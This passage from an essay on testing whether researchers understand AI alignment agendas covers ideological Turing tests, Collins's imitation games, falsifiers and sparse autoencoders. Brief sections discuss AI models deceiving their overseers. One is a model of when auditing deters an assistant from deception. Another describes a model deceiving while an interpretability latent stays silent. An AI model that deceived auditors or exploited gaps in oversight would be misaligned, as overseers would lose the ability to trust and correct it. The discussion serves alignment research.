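A researcher may get stuck because she borrowed the assumption, but she might also have forgotten a detail or know something she can't put into words. It's also possible that nobody knows the answer. Going back to the sources usually shows which explanation is right. If one sentence reminds her and she can then apply the point to a new case, she had only forgotten it. If the sources also rely on the point without justification, she has found a gap in the agenda, which is more valuable than passing the test.

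A writer who never gets stuck may be writing at too general a level. One remedy is to break the argument into smaller claims, using a procedure that an alignment researcher mentored by Hubinger described on an online forum. You take each step of the argument, ask why you believe it, and write the answer as two or more narrower claims. You then repeat this with the new claims, concentrating on the ones most likely to be false.

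The researcher tried this on an argument by Richard Ngo for why AGI would be dangerous. One step says that AGIs will pursue large-scale, long-term goals. It splits into the claim that training reinforces goal-directed behaviour and the claim that the resulting goals will sometimes grow in scope. The researcher couldn't find a very good answer for why goals would grow, and turned that gap into a research question about how to stop them growing.

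The same procedure works on the assumption that an autoencoder recovers the concepts a model actually uses. It splits into three claims:

- The model has only a few concepts active at once.
- Training makes the autoencoder prefer descriptions with few active latents.
- Of all the short descriptions that rebuild the activations well, the autoencoder finds the model's own.

A small calculation shows how the last claim, which is easy to assume without noticing, can fail. Suppose a model represents "harmful" and "request" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are active with strength 1. An autoencoder with one latent for each concept incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single latent with a unit-length direction halfway between them reconstructs the activations just as well, with a penalty of about 1.41λ (√2 times λ). If the two concepts usually appear together, training therefore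 favours a merged latent that doesn't correspond to anything the model represents separately.

Breaking an argument into premises suits some arguments better than others. When the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a canonical argument for AGI ruin with explicit premises and a conclusion, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* replied that people's actual reasons aren't a crisp deduction. People have updated on many lines of evidence, and different lines matter most to different people. This affects how heavily a marker should penalise a missing premise. If two independent claims each have a 50% chance of being true, a conclusion that needs both has a 25% chance of holding, while one that needs only either of them has a 75% chance. A marker who mistakes the second case for the first will penalise writers for leaving out claims they didn't need. The sparse autoencoder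 argument is closer to the first case, so marking it premise by premise is more reasonable.

Markers also need to agree on what the argument was. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), a commenter who had spent a lot of time on MIRI's writing said that deferring to it, as they understood it, would have led them to bad predictions. They were thinking of a scenario in which an AI improves itself within days or months, before anything comparable exists. They added that people now say this was never the prediction, only a possibility consistent with MIRI's model. Another commenter pointed to a 2008 essay that expressed open ambivalence about the speed. A reconstruction of MIRI's view could pass or fail depending on which commenter marked it.

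### The illusion of explanatory depth

The milder version of the test relies on people noticing gaps in their understanding when they try to explain something. Psychologists have good evidence that they do, at least for everyday devices. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) had people rate how well they understood things like zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing detailed explanations of how some of them worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil call the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

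The effect was strong for devices and natural phenomena. It was much weaker for facts such as capital cities, and people's ratings barely changed for film plots or for procedures such as baking. This is slightly worrying for reconstruction tests, because a newcomer may have learned an agenda as something like a plot. For example, she may have learned that neurons were hard to interpret, so researchers proposed superposition, then built autoencoders and found readable latents. She could retell that smoothly and feel no less confident at the end. This is only a guess about how the results carry over to research agendas.

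In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues asked Americans to explain, step by step, how policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions would work. Participants then rated their own understanding lower, and their views became more moderate. Neither happened when people listed reasons for their position. For a reconstruction test, this suggests asking how training an autoencoder would lead to a safer AI system, rather than asking for reasons to support the agenda.

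Only part of this result has held up. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered replications in which people again reported less understanding after explaining a policy, but their views did not become more moderate. So a researcher who finds she can't explain her agenda will probably lower her opinion of her own understanding, but she may well keep believing in the agenda just as firmly.

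These experiments mostly measure how well people think they understand something. Someone who lowers her rating was overconfident by her own later standard, but she doesn't necessarily understand less than a colleague whose rating stayed the same. The colleague might have understood the subject well or failed to notice the gaps in her understanding.

They also provide little evidence about experts. The closest evidence is probably *The Curse of Expertise* (Fisher and Keil, 2016), which found that people overestimated how well they could explain topics from their college subject, apparently because they didn't realise how much they had forgotten. A working alignment researcher uses her knowledge every week, so she may be better calibrated about her methods, but perhaps not about the reasons for the agenda, which she might not have thought about since she joined. She also has no agreed answer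 to check her explanation against, as she would for a lock, because experts still disagree about whether autoencoders help.

### Two reconstructions of the sparse autoencoder case

Both of the following texts are invented. Each writer had the agenda's name and a blank page. The first is fluent.

| Line | Mark |
|---|---|
| 1. We can't align what we can't understand, and neural networks are black boxes. | A slogan. It would support any kind of interpretability research equally well. |
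| 2. Because of superposition, neurons are polysemantic, so we need to study features. | Correct, but it explains nothing. "Polysemantic" means that a neuron responds to several unrelated things, which is the fact that superposition is supposed to explain. With "superposition" replaced by "G1073", a reader could not tell what G1073 was. |
| 3. Sparse autoencoders decompose activations into interpretable features. | The biggest assumption in the agenda, stated as a description of the tool. The writer doesn't ask whether the features are the model's own. |
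| 4. Researchers have found features related to deception in large models. | A result with no claim about what it shows. A probe might have found the same thing. |
| 5. Challenges remain around reconstruction error and scaling. | A concession that changes nothing. Deleting the line would leave the conclusion as it was. |
| 6. Sparse autoencoders are therefore a key tool for AI safety. | Doesn't follow. Nothing above compares them with any other tool. |

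The second writer uses less vocabulary and admits to two gaps.

| Line | Mark |
|---|---|
| 1. I want to know if a model is planning something that its answers don't show, so I need to read its internal states. | States the problem, and says why looking at outputs isn't enough. |
| 2. If I knew what to look for, I could train a probe on examples of it. I'm worried about the things I wouldn't think of. | Gives the reason for preferring autoencoders to simpler tools for this job. |
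| 3. So I need something that lists the model's concepts without my naming them. That only works if they're stored in a regular way. I'm assuming each one is a direction. | Derives the need for the linear representation hypothesis without using its name. |
| 4. An autoencoder looks for a short list of directions that add up to the activations. A short list is only the right thing to look for if few concepts are active at once. | States the sparsity assumption and what it is for. |
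| 5. I don't know why the short list it finds should be the model's own list. It could just be a summary that I find easy to read. | Stuck, in the right place. The research literature hasn't settled this either. |
| 6. If it isn't the model's own, a latent that I've labelled "deception" could stay at zero while the model deceives me. | Works out what the gap in line 5 would mean for safety. |
| 7. I've heard that this works on the biggest models. I'm taking that on trust. | A borrowed assumption, which she identifies as borrowed. |
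| 8. So it's worth training autoencoders alongside probes, as long as 5 and 7 turn out all right. | Follows from the lines above, and claims no more than they support. |

A marker who goes line by line will find all five of the agenda's assumptions in the second text, with the two that the writer cannot support labelled as such. The first text contains only two assumptions, one unexplained and one presented as fact. A marker in a hurry might still prefer the first text because it sounds more like a paper and contains no admissions of ignorance.

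The marker can then check the reconstruction by changing an assumption, for example by asking what would happen to the argument if several thousand concepts were active on every word in next year's models.

The first writer might say that the field will need larger dictionaries and better architectures. Proponents say things like this about many problems, but nothing in her six lines leads to it, and a larger dictionary wouldn't help if the penalty still forced the autoencoder to use only a few latents at a time. The second writer can go back to her line 4 and see that a short list is now the wrong thing to look for, so the autoencoder will merge concepts or leave some out. She still has reason to look for unanticipated concepts, but she needs a different method. Probes are less affected because they don't need the other concepts to be rare. If she is very good, she may question the scenario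 itself, since a model with thousands of overlapping concepts active at once ought to be confusing them too.

### Who passes and who fails

Of the four imitators, the memoriser does best on an ordinary reconstruction test. She passes on recall, and on paraphrase if she has practised. Recovery is harder for her, but if she has learned a list of five assumptions and the tester shows her four, she can find the missing one by elimination. To prevent this, the tester should present the argument as continuous prose, in an unfamiliar order, and sometimes remove nothing.

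Someone who has only picked up the proponents' style passes if the marker reads for overall impression, but should fail if the marker checks what each line contributes. Someone who is good at predicting what proponents would say can write a convincing account of their views, and her weakness shows only when the tester changes an assumption that no proponent has discussed. To rule out answers from an AI system, the tester has to watch the writer work.

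Some able researchers fail this test too. Someone who writes badly or is working in a second language may leave out steps they could easily explain aloud, though ten minutes of questions would usually reveal that they know them. Another may know from long experience which autoencoder results to distrust but be unable to say why. Perhaps the worst mistake is to fail researchers who reconstruct a different argument from the marker's because they think the agenda is valuable for a reason its proponents have not emphasised. It would be better to judge whether the new argument works than to take points off because it departs from a fixed list of five assumptions.

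## Passing as a proponent of a rival agenda

When one person marks a reconstruction of an argument, the result depends on what that person thinks the argument is. In an ideological Turing test (ITT), people who hold a view judge whether someone who rejects it can pass as one of them. For example, a critic who thinks probes are enough would answer questions as if she wanted safety teams to train autoencoders, and autoencoder researchers would try to identify her as the critic.

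### Caplan's proposal

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test on the economics site Econlib in 2011. The economist Paul Krugman had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think, while conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, thought Krugman was congratulating his own side but liked the idea of testing the claim.

Caplan suggested putting himself in a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would then do the same among five libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

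The design has five parts:

- The imitator answers as though he held a view he rejects.
- The controls are real proponents who answer the same questions. Judges can then compare the imitator with actual proponents, who may be vague or inconsistent, and not with an ideal one.
- The questions come from people who hold the view, and the imitator doesn't see them in advance.
- The judges hold the view too. One reader of the post suspected that a liberal playing a conservative would fool other liberals much more easily than he would fool conservatives.
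- The pass criterion says how many judges the imitator has to fool. Caplan only compared two imitators, but a tester could also compare one imitator with chance. Judges who can't tell six people apart will pick the imitator about one time in six, so 5 votes out of 30 would be a clear pass and 15 a clear fail.

A libertarian blogger tried a looser version within days. He reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) that more readers thought his imitation of a liberal had failed than thought it had succeeded. They already knew he was a libertarian, so they were on their guard. He also blamed the failure partly on using little aggressive rhetoric. If he was right, his readers were partly judging his tone, which would favour an imitator who has picked up the proponents' style over one who knows their reasons.

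Conviction may also affect whether someone can pass. A former socialist who commented on Caplan's post said he could still state the arguments for socialism but would have trouble making them persuasive, because he no longer believed them. Another reader objected that people can repeat an opponent's argument without understanding it. Asking unexpected questions partly addresses this objection.

Caplan also thought the test could help judge whether a position is true. He considers a position less likely to be true if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely if learning to explain it nearly always leads to agreement. This inference seems doubtful for alignment agendas, because the people who learn one thoroughly are often those who already found it promising, so their agreement may only reflect who chose to study it.

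### Steelmanning and restating a view

Steelmanning means building the best case for a position, whether or not anyone holds it. The critic of autoencoders might argue that safety teams should train them because doing so teaches new staff a lot about how language models work. That could be a decent argument, but even a good steelman can fail an ITT if the judges wonder why a proponent would make it. A faithful imitation sometimes has to include a weak argument because the proponents rely on it.

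A critic can also restate a view to a proponent until he accepts the restatement. Suppose she says, "You think autoencoders find the concepts a model uses." He replies that he thinks they find some of them, and that some would be enough to catch problems in an audit. She corrects her sentence and he accepts it, but part of the understanding in it came from him. In an ideological Turing test (ITT), nobody corrects her, and she also has to answer follow-up questions.

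Restating is usually better than an ITT for a critic who only wants to avoid attacking a view that nobody holds, because it corrects her mistakes. If she fails an ITT, she may learn only that she made some.

### Choosing the proponents and the questions

An alignment agenda may have a dozen proponents, while a political ideology has millions. Sympathetic readers can't take the proponents' place, and neither can a newcomer who trains good autoencoders without knowing why they're needed.

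Proponents may still disagree. One might want autoencoders for discovering unanticipated concepts, and another for monitoring known ones. A tester can check how serious this disagreement is by first running the vote with only real proponents. If the judges regularly reject fellow proponents, the agenda has no common position for anyone to imitate.

In a small field, judges may recognise a colleague's writing. Someone outside the test could rewrite all the answers in the same plain style, which would also stop tone from deciding the votes. If an agenda has only one proponent, nobody is left to serve as a control, and the best available check is probably for the researcher to restate the view to that proponent.

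The questions matter at least as much as the people. Here are some for the sparse autoencoder agenda:

| Vocabulary is enough | The answer needs an assumption |
|---|---|
| What is superposition? | Suppose a model has more neurons than concepts. Would you still want to read its concepts from its activations? |
| Why do autoencoders matter for safety? | A probe has caught every deceptive answer in your tests. What would you use an autoencoder for now? |
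| What are the limits of current autoencoders? | A new autoencoder halves the reconstruction error, but its labels fail on fresh text. Is it an improvement? |
| Do autoencoders scale? | You can afford to interpret one layer of the strongest model or every layer of a small one. Which do you choose? |

Two proponents might answer a question in the right-hand column differently, so the judges need to look at the reasons. If they ask about the successful probe, someone who knows only the vocabulary will probably say that autoencoders find interpretable features. A proponent might say that her tests cover only the kinds of deception she thought of. Or she might concede that the probe is enough for deception and say she wants the autoencoder for everything else. Both of the proponent's answers rely on the assumption that there are dangerous concepts nobody has anticipated.

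### Collins's first imitation game

The best evidence on whether specialists can spot an outsider comes from *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016), in which a sociologist reports his two attempts to pass as a physicist. Collins had studied the physicists who look for gravitational waves (tiny ripples in space) since 1972. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, he went to nearly every conference and workshop they held. He could discuss their physics fairly well over lunch, but he couldn't do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build a detector.

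Collins calls this interactional expertise, which means mastering a specialist field's language without being able to do its work. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work.

For the first game, in the mid-2000s, a gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read the seven pairs of answers with the names removed. They knew that Collins had written one answer in each pair. Seven said they couldn't tell which answers were his, and two decided that Collins was the real physicist.

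This is quite strong evidence for such a small test. If each judge had a 30% chance of identifying him, independently of the others, all nine would fail only about 4% of the time (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). However, the judges all read the same 14 answers, so their verdicts were not really independent, and a different set of seven questions might have exposed him.

The rules also helped him, because they did not allow mathematical questions. *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of a book by Collins and his colleague Robert Evans, points out that a single mathematical problem would surely tell a sociologist from a physicist. Collins and Evans defend the rule by saying that physicists don't do mathematics when they talk in meetings, referee papers or judge grant proposals. The reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said that mathematics was central to his work.

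Barring mathematics would matter less in a test on the sparse autoencoder agenda, since most of that agenda's assumptions can be argued about in words. But it would still hide some gaps in an imitator's understanding. Someone who can't follow the calculation showing that a sparsity penalty can favour merging two concepts may not see why an autoencoder's latents might differ from the model's own concepts.

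The game also left out one difficulty of an ITT, arguing for something you reject, because Collins liked the physicists and their project.

### The second game

By 2015, Collins had been going to about one physics meeting a year, and he wanted to know how much he had forgotten. A physics professor at Cardiff University set eight new questions. Most describe a situation and ask what follows from it. One asks what a detector with ten times the laser power would gain at different frequencies. Another asks what it would imply if the detectors ran for five years, through a supernova in our galaxy and 200 gamma-ray bursts, and found nothing. Someone testing an alignment researcher could copy this style of question.

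Nine people answered: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. The markers saw all 72 answers in random order and scored each from 1 ("Does not know GW physics") to 4 ("Knows GW physics"), so each person could get between 8 and 32 points. The table shows the average for each group.

| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 informed social scientists | Marks from 2 ordinary social scientists | Marks from Collins |
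|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 informed social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists gave Collins marks close to those of the real specialists and well above everyone else's. It's unclear how close, because the table gives only an average for the three real specialists, and one of them may have scored below 25. Collins also organised the test he took, and the markers were rating knowledge, which is slightly different from picking out an impostor.

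The ordinary social scientists could barely tell the groups apart. They gave every group between 17 and 20, with Collins at the top, while the specialists gave between 17 and 27. Collins later asked two physicists from a university where few people work on gravitational waves to mark the answers. On average they gave the specialists 22 and everyone else 18, including Collins, but one of them was marking almost at random. So the judges in an ITT need to be specialists in the particular agenda. People from elsewhere in AI safety would be easier to recruit, but they might judge more like the two outside physicists than the four specialists.

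The other physicists' own answers were surprisingly weak, scoring 19 points, only two more than the informed social scientists. These physicists worked in the same department as the specialists, and the one who did best had learned what he knew from seminars, papers he had read for review committees, and articles at about the level of *Scientific American*. An interpretability researcher who sits near the autoencoder team may similarly know less about its agenda than the researcher or the team thinks.

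The reviewer in Physics World would sooner trust a physicist from another field to referee a paper on gravitational waves than a sociologist who could pass as a specialist, citing physicists' skill with mathematics, instruments and data. The sociologist did much better than the physicists on these questions, but the game hardly tested those skills.

### How Collins's knowledge went out of date

Collins marked the answers himself four months after writing his own, when he could recognise only two of them. He gave himself 28 and the specialists 23, then looked into why he had marked the specialists so low.

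One question was about the Einstein Telescope, a proposed underground detector. It would be underground partly to reduce gravity gradients, which are changes in the gravitational pull on a detector's mirrors as nearby matter moves. Collins thought the main cause was wind changing the density of the air, and that a fairly shallow tunnel would deal with it. Physicists had thought so too about ten years earlier, but they had since found that air had little effect and that the serious problem was tiny ripples in the ground, which would require a much deeper tunnel. Collins had missed this change, so he believed he was right and all the specialists were wrong.

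A critic who learned a rival agenda two years ago could easily attack an assumption that its proponents have since dropped, and she might do so confidently because she once understood the agenda well. The record of a pass should therefore include the date of the test.

Collins thought he could repair technical gaps like this with a short conversation. He was more worried about losing his sense of whom to take seriously. In 1996, the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper claiming that gamma-ray bursts coincided with gravitational waves he had reported years before. Collins asked around and found that he was the only person who had read it, because Weber's credibility had fallen so low. To an outsider, the paper looked like it could win a Nobel Prize. Someone who had learned the field only from its journals might have cited it and given himself away.

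By 2015, Collins was losing this kind of knowledge. He saved emails that 45 people sent in the first two days after a promising signal appeared. He roughly knew 20 of those people, and thought he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. Judges in an ITT are likely to notice when an imitator cites a paper that nobody respects. But the imitator could make that mistake and still understand the agenda's assumptions, so a tester should ask the judges why they voted as they did.

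### Whether interactional expertise is understanding

Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that a community needs both practice and language to develop its way of understanding something, but that an individual can acquire that understanding from conversation alone. The boldest version of their claim, the strong interactional hypothesis, is that someone with only interactional expertise can in principle become as fluent as a practitioner, so that no test using language alone could tell them apart.

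They admit that the hypothesis may be wrong. They didn't really believe it when they started running imitation games in which blind people pretended to be sighted, and they were surprised not to find a point where it failed. Blind people were much better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind, which Collins explains by saying that blind people spend their lives hearing sighted people talk. A reader of Caplan's post made a similar prediction about minorities, saying that as an American Jew he could pretend to be Christian far better than his Christian friends could pretend to be Jewish. If this carries over to alignment, researchers with unpopular agendas should be better at passing as proponents of popular ones than the reverse, because they hear the popular arguments all the time.

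The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave practice a much bigger role, arguing that computers couldn't be intelligent without bodies that let them deal with the world as people do. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman who had severe disabilities from birth but spoke fluently. Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger answered that she still had a body with a front and a back. Collins and Evans side with Lenat about Madeleine, though they don't consider the published account of her very reliable.

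More evidence may not settle the matter, because Collins and Evans can say that someone who fails an imitation game hadn't talked enough with practitioners, while their critics can say that someone who passes must have picked up some of the practice along the way. One researcher found that people with more practical experience understood things better, but Collins and Evans point out that such people also hear more of practitioners' talk.

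The dispute is partly over the word "understanding". Collins and Evans mean something that conversation or questions can test, and they separate it from being able to do the work. Someone who passes a thorough enough imitation game therefore understands the subject almost by definition. The reviewer in Physics World seems to mean the judgement that comes from doing physics, which no amount of conversation would demonstrate.

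For testing whether someone understands an agenda's assumptions, Collins and Evans's definition seems close to the right one. The abilities on Hills's list, such as working out what follows if a reason changes, are skills in handling arguments. A critic can see what an autoencoder's latents would have to be for the agenda to work without being able to train one. Practice probably still helps. The agenda's third assumption is that autoencoders find the model's own concepts, and someone who has labelled hundreds of latents and watched convincing labels fail on new text may judge it differently from someone who has only talked about it.

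Collins once argued about this kind of assumption without being able to do the work. In 2000 he had a heated disagreement with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors with arms four kilometres long. Collins said that Barish couldn't build these $100 million machines with confidence until physicists had done more basic research on noise, using a prototype with 40-metre arms. Barish replied that the prototype was already precise enough. What counts is the change in an arm's length divided by its length, and the prototype could measure changes of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres:

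10⁻¹⁹ / 40 = 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ for the prototype, and 10⁻¹⁹ / 4,000 = 2.5 × 10⁻²³ for the full-size detector.

Barish argued that the same precision over longer arms would make the detector 100 times more sensitive, and that the rest was engineering. His argument works only if the bigger machine doesn't add serious new noise. This resembles the assumption that autoencoders which work on small models will also work on the strongest ones. Collins had clearly found a weak point worth arguing about, but he based his case on the arguments of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, so it's hard to say how much of the understanding was his own.

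### Zhu's account of Christiano's agenda

In two cases in alignment, someone wrote out another researcher's agenda and that researcher had some chance to respond. Neither was a real ITT, because there were no controls and everyone knew who the writer was.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018) explained Christiano's plan at the time for building powerful AI assistants that only try to help their users. Zhu found the agenda exciting but had been very confused about it, and had asked Christiano to clarify it many times. Christiano endorsed the final version as a reasonable representation of his views, with no major disagreements, but earlier drafts contained serious errors that he asked Zhu to correct. So even someone who liked the agenda and could question its author got important things wrong after a lot of effort.

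Zhu doesn't say what those errors were, but describes several common misreadings. The most instructive is about how the plan keeps AI systems aligned. The plan starts with a weak assistant that is already aligned. Many copies of it work together as a team, which is more capable than a single copy and helps train a new, faster assistant. Developers repeat these steps until the assistants are very powerful.

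In the plan, imitating the team mostly just gets each new assistant started. The assistant also has to explain its reasoning, and the team audits some of those explanations at random and punishes any sign of subversion very heavily. Readers often think that each new assistant simply learns to imitate the team. Small errors would build up if that were so. With invented numbers, if every round preserved 99% of what mattered, 100 rounds would preserve only about 37%.

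A simple model shows what this relies on. Suppose the team audits a fraction p of the assistant's actions, undetected deception gains the assistant g, and getting caught costs it L. Deception doesn't pay as long as

p · L > (1 − p) · g.

If the team audits 1% of actions, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the gain, assuming an audit always uncovers deception. If it does so only half the time, the penalty has to be more than 199 times the gain, and if the team never recognises deception, no penalty is large enough. A critic with the common misreading would attack the claim that each copy is nearly perfect, which the agenda doesn't depend on, and miss the assumption it does rest on, that the team can recognise deception in an assistant it is training.

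Two further assumptions concern corrigibility, which here means that a system wants to check with its operators and is very cautious about whether it is really helping them. Christiano thought that corrigibility had a simple core that people could teach to AI systems, and that a somewhat corrigible system would want to become more so. According to Zhu, Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the whole agenda if corrigibility were not learnable or robust. A good ITT question is therefore what remains of the plan if slightly corrigible systems tend to become less corrigible with training. Someone who answers that developers should just collect more training data hasn't understood how much the plan depends on the second assumption.

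Even in the version Christiano endorsed, Zhu admits to still being confused about one part of the theory. Evidently, a proponent can accept a restatement by someone who hasn't understood everything. Such a restatement can still be very useful. One reader later said that the FAQ first made the whole agenda comprehensible to them and was a major factor in their decision to work on it.

In the discussion of the FAQ, Yudkowsky wrote his guess at where he and Christiano disagreed, and this time Christiano's correction is on record. Yudkowsky argued that if you could inspect each step of an AI's thinking and know that the steps added up to something intelligent and safe, you would already have solved alignment. Christiano thought this argument relied on a misreading of his proposal. He hoped only that if an AI has learned how to cause a catastrophe, it shouldn't be much harder to get an explanation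 of how a particular decision would cause one. Another commenter felt that the two were progressing mainly by Christiano rejecting Yudkowsky's interpretations, which was bound to be slow because there are many more wrong interpretations than right ones.

### Soares's imaginary researchers

In a 2022 post, Nate Soares of MIRI argued that most alignment research ignores what he calls the sharp left turn, a point at which an AI's abilities start to work in many new areas while its alignment does not carry over. He made the case through short dialogues with imaginary versions of about ten researchers. He warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of their proposals, and that he was putting less effort into passing their ideological Turing tests than would be virtuous. He showed a few of the dialogues to the people in them, but this delayed the post, so he published it without feedback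 from most of the researchers.

The imaginary Neel Nanda says only, "What if we get a lot of interpretability?" No judge would mistake this for a proponent's case, since it states a goal but no assumptions. Soares replies that interpretability would solve his problem only if the tools kept working after the sharp left turn, the AI's design let people aim it at a concept of their choice, and the tools provided enough understanding to do the aiming. A proponent who hopes to catch a deceptive model in an audit may not assume all of this.

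Soares could still be right that interpretability leaves his problem unsolved. Saying that an agenda leaves something out probably requires less understanding of it than saying that one of its assumptions is false. But in several of his objections, he does say that an assumption is false. For example, he thinks a proposal for eliciting an AI's knowledge implicitly assumes that most new abilities come from slow progress during training. He would need to ask the proposal's supporters to know whether they assume that.

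In the part of the post that uses real quotations, the researchers correct their critics. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman were studying how an AI should extend goals it learned in familiar situations to unfamiliar ones. One of their examples was an image classifier that detects when its training labels fit two different features. Rob Bensinger, who helped Soares with the post, objected that making an image classifier more cautious is a different problem from making a powerful AI safe. Gorman agreed that alignment isn't just a larger version of the classifier's problem, but she thought researchers need a small version they can study today, and that some of the methods might generalise.

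Armstrong added that the classifier was a much simplified example. The aim was for an AI's goals to update whenever its picture of the world changed, so that alignment would improve along with capability. Soares summarised this as wanting alignment to generalise when capabilities do, while getting image classifiers to ask for labels on ambiguous data. He still didn't see how the classifier work would help alignment generalise. By then he was disagreeing with Armstrong's actual belief that practical experiments on narrow systems will produce the theoretical insights needed.

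### Written tests and language models

Collins passed his first game with seven written answers, and an applicant can now have a language model write such answers. A model trained on an agenda's papers and posts can reproduce their vocabulary, tone and usual concessions. It also avoids the former socialist's problem, because it can argue for a view the applicant rejects without sounding less convinced. Even a model with only a potemkin understanding of the agenda might write answers good enough for the applicant to pass.

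A tester can check how easily a language model can pass a written test by mixing its answers with those of real proponents. If the judges accept the model's answers as often as the proponents', passing a take-home test is almost no evidence that a researcher understands the agenda. The tester should then ask the questions in person, without a computer.

Asking about things that proponents know but don't publish may also seem promising. Collins and Evans stress spoken conversation, and Collins argued in the 1990s that computers couldn't be intelligent because they can't take part in a society as people do. A language model learns from a huge amount of writing, which is not the same as spending ten years talking with physicists. A reader could not have learned from Weber's 1996 paper that the field was ignoring it. When Collins and his colleagues tested the paper on a physics preprint server's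 automated screening in 2015, it passed without any problem.

Asking which papers the proponents ignore would wrongly fail a careful outsider who learned the argument from the literature, and it would favour an imitator who knows the proponents better than their reasons. It is fairer to change the situation and ask the applicant to keep answering as a proponent. Suppose the examiner says that someone has invented a probe that needs no labelled examples and finds concepts nobody chose in advance. An imitator who thinks the proponents are loyal to autoencoders will probably defend autoencoders against the new probe. Many real proponents would be delighted, because they wanted autoencoders in order to find those concepts.

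## Naming observations that would count against an agenda

In the third check, people name in advance the observations, or falsifiers, that would persuade them that a method doesn't provide what they wanted it for. A proponent of autoencoders who would swap them for a better probe knows what she wanted them for, so she can probably name such observations.

In a sensible version of this test, the examiner picks an assumption and gives the applicant ten minutes to write down an observation that would count against it, how likely she thinks that observation is, and what she would conclude from it. The examiner then plays a proponent of the agenda who has seen the observation and isn't worried. If the agenda relies on sparse autoencoders, for example, he might say the dictionary was too small. The applicant has to decide whether this is a good excuse and how someone could check it.

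The follow-up matters more than the answer, because an applicant can name an observation that would count against an agenda without knowing which assumption it would undermine or what else could have caused it. Anyone can say it would count against the sparse autoencoder agenda if autoencoders didn't work, and an applicant who has read the right blog post can say it would count against the agenda if probes did better. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who give better answers understand agendas better, so the case for this check rests on argument and a few public attempts at something similar.

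### Why a failed prediction rarely settles anything

The philosopher Karl Popper made falsification famous. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. Popper concluded that a scientific theory has to rule something out, and that its supporters should look for whatever it rules out. He admired Einstein's theory of gravity because it would have failed if starlight had not bent near the Sun by the amount it predicted. He criticised Freud's psychology because he thought it could explain any behaviour.

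Real theories are harder to refute than the claim about swans. The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that a theory makes predictions only together with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the theory or one of those assumptions is wrong, but not which. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated with Newton's laws. They blamed an unknown planet, and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, some of them blamed another unknown planet, but it didn't exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

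It can be quite reasonable to blame one of the other assumptions. Suppose a researcher is 80% confident that autoencoders find a model's own concepts and 60% confident that her training text was broad enough. To keep things simple, assume that she will find a latent for refusal if both are true and won't if either is false. She doesn't find one. Her confidence in autoencoders should then be

(0.8 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 62%,

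while her confidence in the training text falls from 60% to about 23%. She is right to suspect the text first. But if she had checked the text beforehand and was 95% sure of it, the same failure would have cut her confidence in autoencoders from 80% to about 17%. An applicant who understands this will say what she would check before running the experiment, as well as what result would worry her.

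The philosopher Imre Lakatos described a research programme as having a hard core of claims that its members won't give up and a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust over the years when predictions fail. He didn't think this was irrational. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments led to new predictions, some of which came true, and degenerating if they only explained away failures.

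For the sparse autoencoder agenda, the hard core, which researchers refuse to abandon, is probably the idea that they can find a model's concepts without naming them first. The protective belt includes the size of the dictionary, the training text and the exact form of the sparsity penalty. A load-bearing assumption is one the argument needs. It need not be part of the hard core, because researchers can refuse to abandon the wrong assumptions.

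### Five marks of a good falsifier

An assumption leads to a prediction, and the falsifier is the prediction failing. Here is an invented prediction for the sparse autoencoder agenda. Researchers find the latent that best matches refusal in a chat model and force it to zero on 500 new harmful prompts, and the model's refusal rate drops by at least 20 percentage points. A good falsifier has five marks:

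1. The prediction follows from a named assumption. In this case it is the third, that the autoencoder recovers the concepts the model uses. If the model uses this latent's concept to decide when to refuse, removing it should change what the model does.
2. It is specific. The example gives the number of prompts and the size of the drop, so nobody can argue afterwards about whether it came true.
3. Someone could observe the result in time to act on it. This experiment might take a few days.
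4. Proponents would accept the failure as a problem. They might object here that the model spreads refusal over several latents. The applicant could ask them first and change the prediction to allow for removing, say, ten.
5. A rival view makes the prediction less likely. A sceptic who thinks latents are only readable summaries of the activations would expect a smaller drop.

The last mark is easy to miss. Suppose the prediction has a 20% chance of failing if the assumption is true and a 70% chance if the sceptic is right. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29, so someone who gave the assumption a 50% chance should lower that to about 22%. If the sceptic had expected the same large drop with the same confidence, the ratio would be 1, and the result would not be evidence for either side.

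### Cruxes

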